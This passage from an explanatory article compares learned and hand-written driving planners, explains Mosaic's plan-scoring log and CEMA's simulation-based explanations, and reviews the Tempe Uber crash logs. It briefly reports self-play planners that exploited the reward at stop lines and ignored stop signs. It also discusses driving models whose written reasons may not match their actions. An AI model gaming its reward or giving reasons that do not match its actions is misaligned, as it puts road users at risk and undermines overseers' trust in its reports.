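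Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. UniAD's planner hit a standing car 31 times out of 80, while the best textbook planner did so 13 times. The textbook planners brought no gain against cars that steered at the test car, because UniAD's predictions didn't anticipate the turn.

These results don't show that textbook planners beat learned ones in general. UniAD dates from 2023, and a newer learned model scored 44.9 on the same scenes. HUGSIM also doesn't penalize driving in the oncoming lane, which may have raised the score of a planner that is good at driving around stationary cars.

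Replacing the planner can also help engineers assign responsibility for crashes. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and either perception or planning could be at fault.

### Where learned planners win

GIGAFLOW learned to drive in simulation among copies of itself, without training on nuPlan's recordings. Its score of 93.8 beats both PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\*. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that planners trained this way may not behave like human drivers, so they may be unpredictable and coordinate badly with people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that similar planners for the Estonian city of Tartu ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied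 too much on other cars to cooperate.

Learned planners can also cope better in unfamiliar places. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on 1,182 scenes absent from their training data. The scenes came from San Francisco and four German cities, and many were crowded with pedestrians and cyclists. CaRL, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 72.6, and PDM-Closed scored 48.1.

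PDM-Closed and CaRL both avoided causing a collision in 89% of scenes when other traffic replayed its recorded movements. PDM-Closed lost points mainly because it covered only about half the distance the human drivers did, compared with 83% for CaRL. Planners that learned by imitation failed dangerously more often. One scored 90 on the usual nuPlan scenes but 21.5 in Munich.

CaRL could use the opposite lane to drive round parked vehicles, which most of the others failed to do. PDM-Closed's result therefore partly reflects its lack of this manoeuvre. CaRL's training reward also resembles the benchmark's scoring, so the objection to PDM-Closed applies to CaRL too. Canevaro and colleagues did not test RAD.

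On this evidence, engineers can score and check plans with hand-written code without losing performance, and they have good reason to let a network propose some of the plans. The evidence is weaker on rare crashes, because the 1,118 standard nuPlan scenes last 15 seconds each, less than five hours of driving in total.

### How Mosaic records a choice

Mosaic can link each rejected plan to the planner that proposed it and the reason for rejecting it. It gives each remaining plan a score:

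$$S = S_{\text{collision}} \times S_{\text{road}} \times S_{\text{direction}} \times G_{\text{progress}} \times S_{\text{performance}}$$

The first three factors fall when a plan involves a collision, leaves the road or goes against traffic, and if any of them is zero, the total is zero. The progress factor penalises plans that barely move. Performance is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 7), progress (5) and comfort (2).

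Suppose the car is rolling up to the truck, one planner proposes waiting and the other proposes passing. With illustrative values, the log might contain:

| | Wait | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Collision check | Passed | Passed |
| Direction | 1 | 0.5 |
| Progress factor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Performance | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Total | 0.34 | 0.44 |

The car passes the truck. Waiting lost half its score for lack of progress, and passing lost half for using the oncoming lane. If the truck had been so long that passing it reduced the direction score to zero, the car would have waited. A simple safety shield would have recorded only that no rule forbade the pass. This log also records that the car could have waited and why waiting scored lower.

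In 52.6% of time steps, though, the two plans scored equally, and a default setting made Mosaic use the learned one. The log doesn't show why the network proposed that plan. The collision check also covers only vehicles the car has detected, so a hidden oncoming car would not have changed any number in the table. The check assumes that detected vehicles keep the same speed and direction.

### Explaining a decision by simulating others

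CEMA, from Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, can explain a decision without access to the planner's internal calculations. Unlike the method that Nashed and colleagues apply to an MDP, it needs only a model that can simulate how the car and other road users might behave. For the truck, it would work like this:

1. Return to a moment before the car pulled out.
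2. Simulate what could have happened from there 100 times, varying what the other road users do.
3. Separate the simulations in which the car passes from those in which it doesn't.
4. Compare the average results of the two groups, such as travel time and collisions. The largest difference gives the purpose of the action.
5. Find which movements of other vehicles best predict whether the car passes. These give the external causes.

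Suppose the car passes in 60 of 100 simulations and takes 12 seconds on average to get beyond the truck, while in the other 40 it takes 50 seconds. CEMA would report that passing saves time. If the truck stays still in nearly all the simulations where the car passes and moves off in most of the others, CEMA would also cite the stationary truck.

The causes CEMA identified matched expert explanations in the four scenes its developers tested, and it still found the main causes when they put 20 vehicles in one of them. But simulations can easily miss rare dangers. In one example, CEMA's explanation is "Not stopping doesn't cause a collision". If passing the truck had the 0.002 chance of a collision used earlier, there would be an 89% chance that none of the 60 simulated passes ended in one. The passenger could then be told that passing doesn't cause a collision, even though the planner's decision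 carried a small risk. Engineers should deliberately simulate dangerous cases and have the software state the estimated risk.

Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to explain the car's behaviour in animated scenes. Another 200 people then rated CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. CEMA's explanations scored about 0.2 points higher when they were unmarked, but the difference was not significant when bold type identified them.

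Participants also reported slightly more trust in self-driving cars after reading the explanations. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that more trust isn't necessarily an improvement. Participants in this study didn't have to predict the car's next move or spot a mistake.

### Cars that put their reasons into words

Some driving models plan a path and also write a reason for it, but they must plan quickly, which limits how much they can write. LAD, the language-based planner that Ghosh and colleagues built alongside RAD, takes 43 milliseconds to produce a plan without text and 102 milliseconds to produce one with up to ten tokens of text, enough for a short phrase.

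LAD can always produce a plan without writing anything, so its written explanation may have little to do with the plan. Training it on questions and answers about driving raised its score from 68.9 to 70.8, which suggests that language helped it learn but doesn't show that any particular sentence affected a plan.

The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes models that produce text and a path from the same internal features, without the path explicitly depending on the text. It suggests testing whether deleting an important object from the reasoning changes the path predictably. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) instead removes the object from the scene and has the model produce both its reasoning and its path again.

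Models differ in whether their written reasoning influences their actions. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), the VLADriveBench study altered the written reasoning of several models and found that the reasoning influenced the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of ORION. A manufacturer therefore needs test results for the exact model it installs.

*Drive the Thoughts* studies a check that compares the written reasoning with the planned path while the car is driving. This could catch a model that writes "yielding" and then accelerates, but not one that gives a false reason for waiting, because the car stands still whatever the reason.

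### What the logs revealed in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was in the driving seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's logs to reconstruct its decisions in a 2019 report:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
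| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Switched to "other" and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Switched to "bicycle", recognised the danger and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Began to slow down and sounded an alert |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it detected the pedestrian and 39 mph just before it hit her. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to recognise that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Engineers had added the one-second braking delay to prevent unnecessary emergency braking, and they relied on the operator to intervene, but the operator had been looking at her phone.

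Investigators could identify these faults without knowing why the perception software kept changing its classifications. The faults were in how people had chosen to use the software's output, and the log recorded that output in named categories. If a single network had turned camera images directly into steering and braking, investigators would have had the video and the car's movements but no record of the changing classifications.

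The log didn't determine who was held responsible for the crash. The Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing factor. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The operator, who had not designed the one-second delay, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Dividing the work

A sensible design for the car behind the truck would use neural networks to detect the truck and estimate whether the oncoming lane is clear. The networks should output named objects with probabilities and keep a history of any changes, because those entries mattered most in Tempe. A learned planner and a hand-written one can then both propose manoeuvres, as in Mosaic, provided at least one can pass the truck.

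Hand-written code should check and score the proposals, and a named person should be responsible for every weight and exception. The code adds little computing time. Mosaic needed 2.0 seconds per scene, compared with 1.7 for FlowDrive\* alone. The checker should also allow for vehicles the car can't see, which Mosaic's doesn't. The scores can provide the passenger's explanation, and an engineer can use simulations to investigate what would have changed the decision. A language model may help word the explanation, but its account of its own reasoning shouldn't be the only record.

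Some deployed systems already divide the work similarly. In December 2025 Waymo described large learned models that use learned representations as well as named objects and road features. It also described a separate layer in the car that checks the proposed path. Mobileye publishes formulas for safe distances and uses them to limit what its planner may do. In 2024 Tesla instead replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a single network trained on video. A driver must supervise the system, though Tesla has also used its learned software in robotaxis.

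These public descriptions don't show what the companies log. A regulator or fleet buyer could ask each company for the complete record of one pass and one long wait, including the alternatives the car's software evaluated, and check whether an investigator could use it to answer the questions they would ask.
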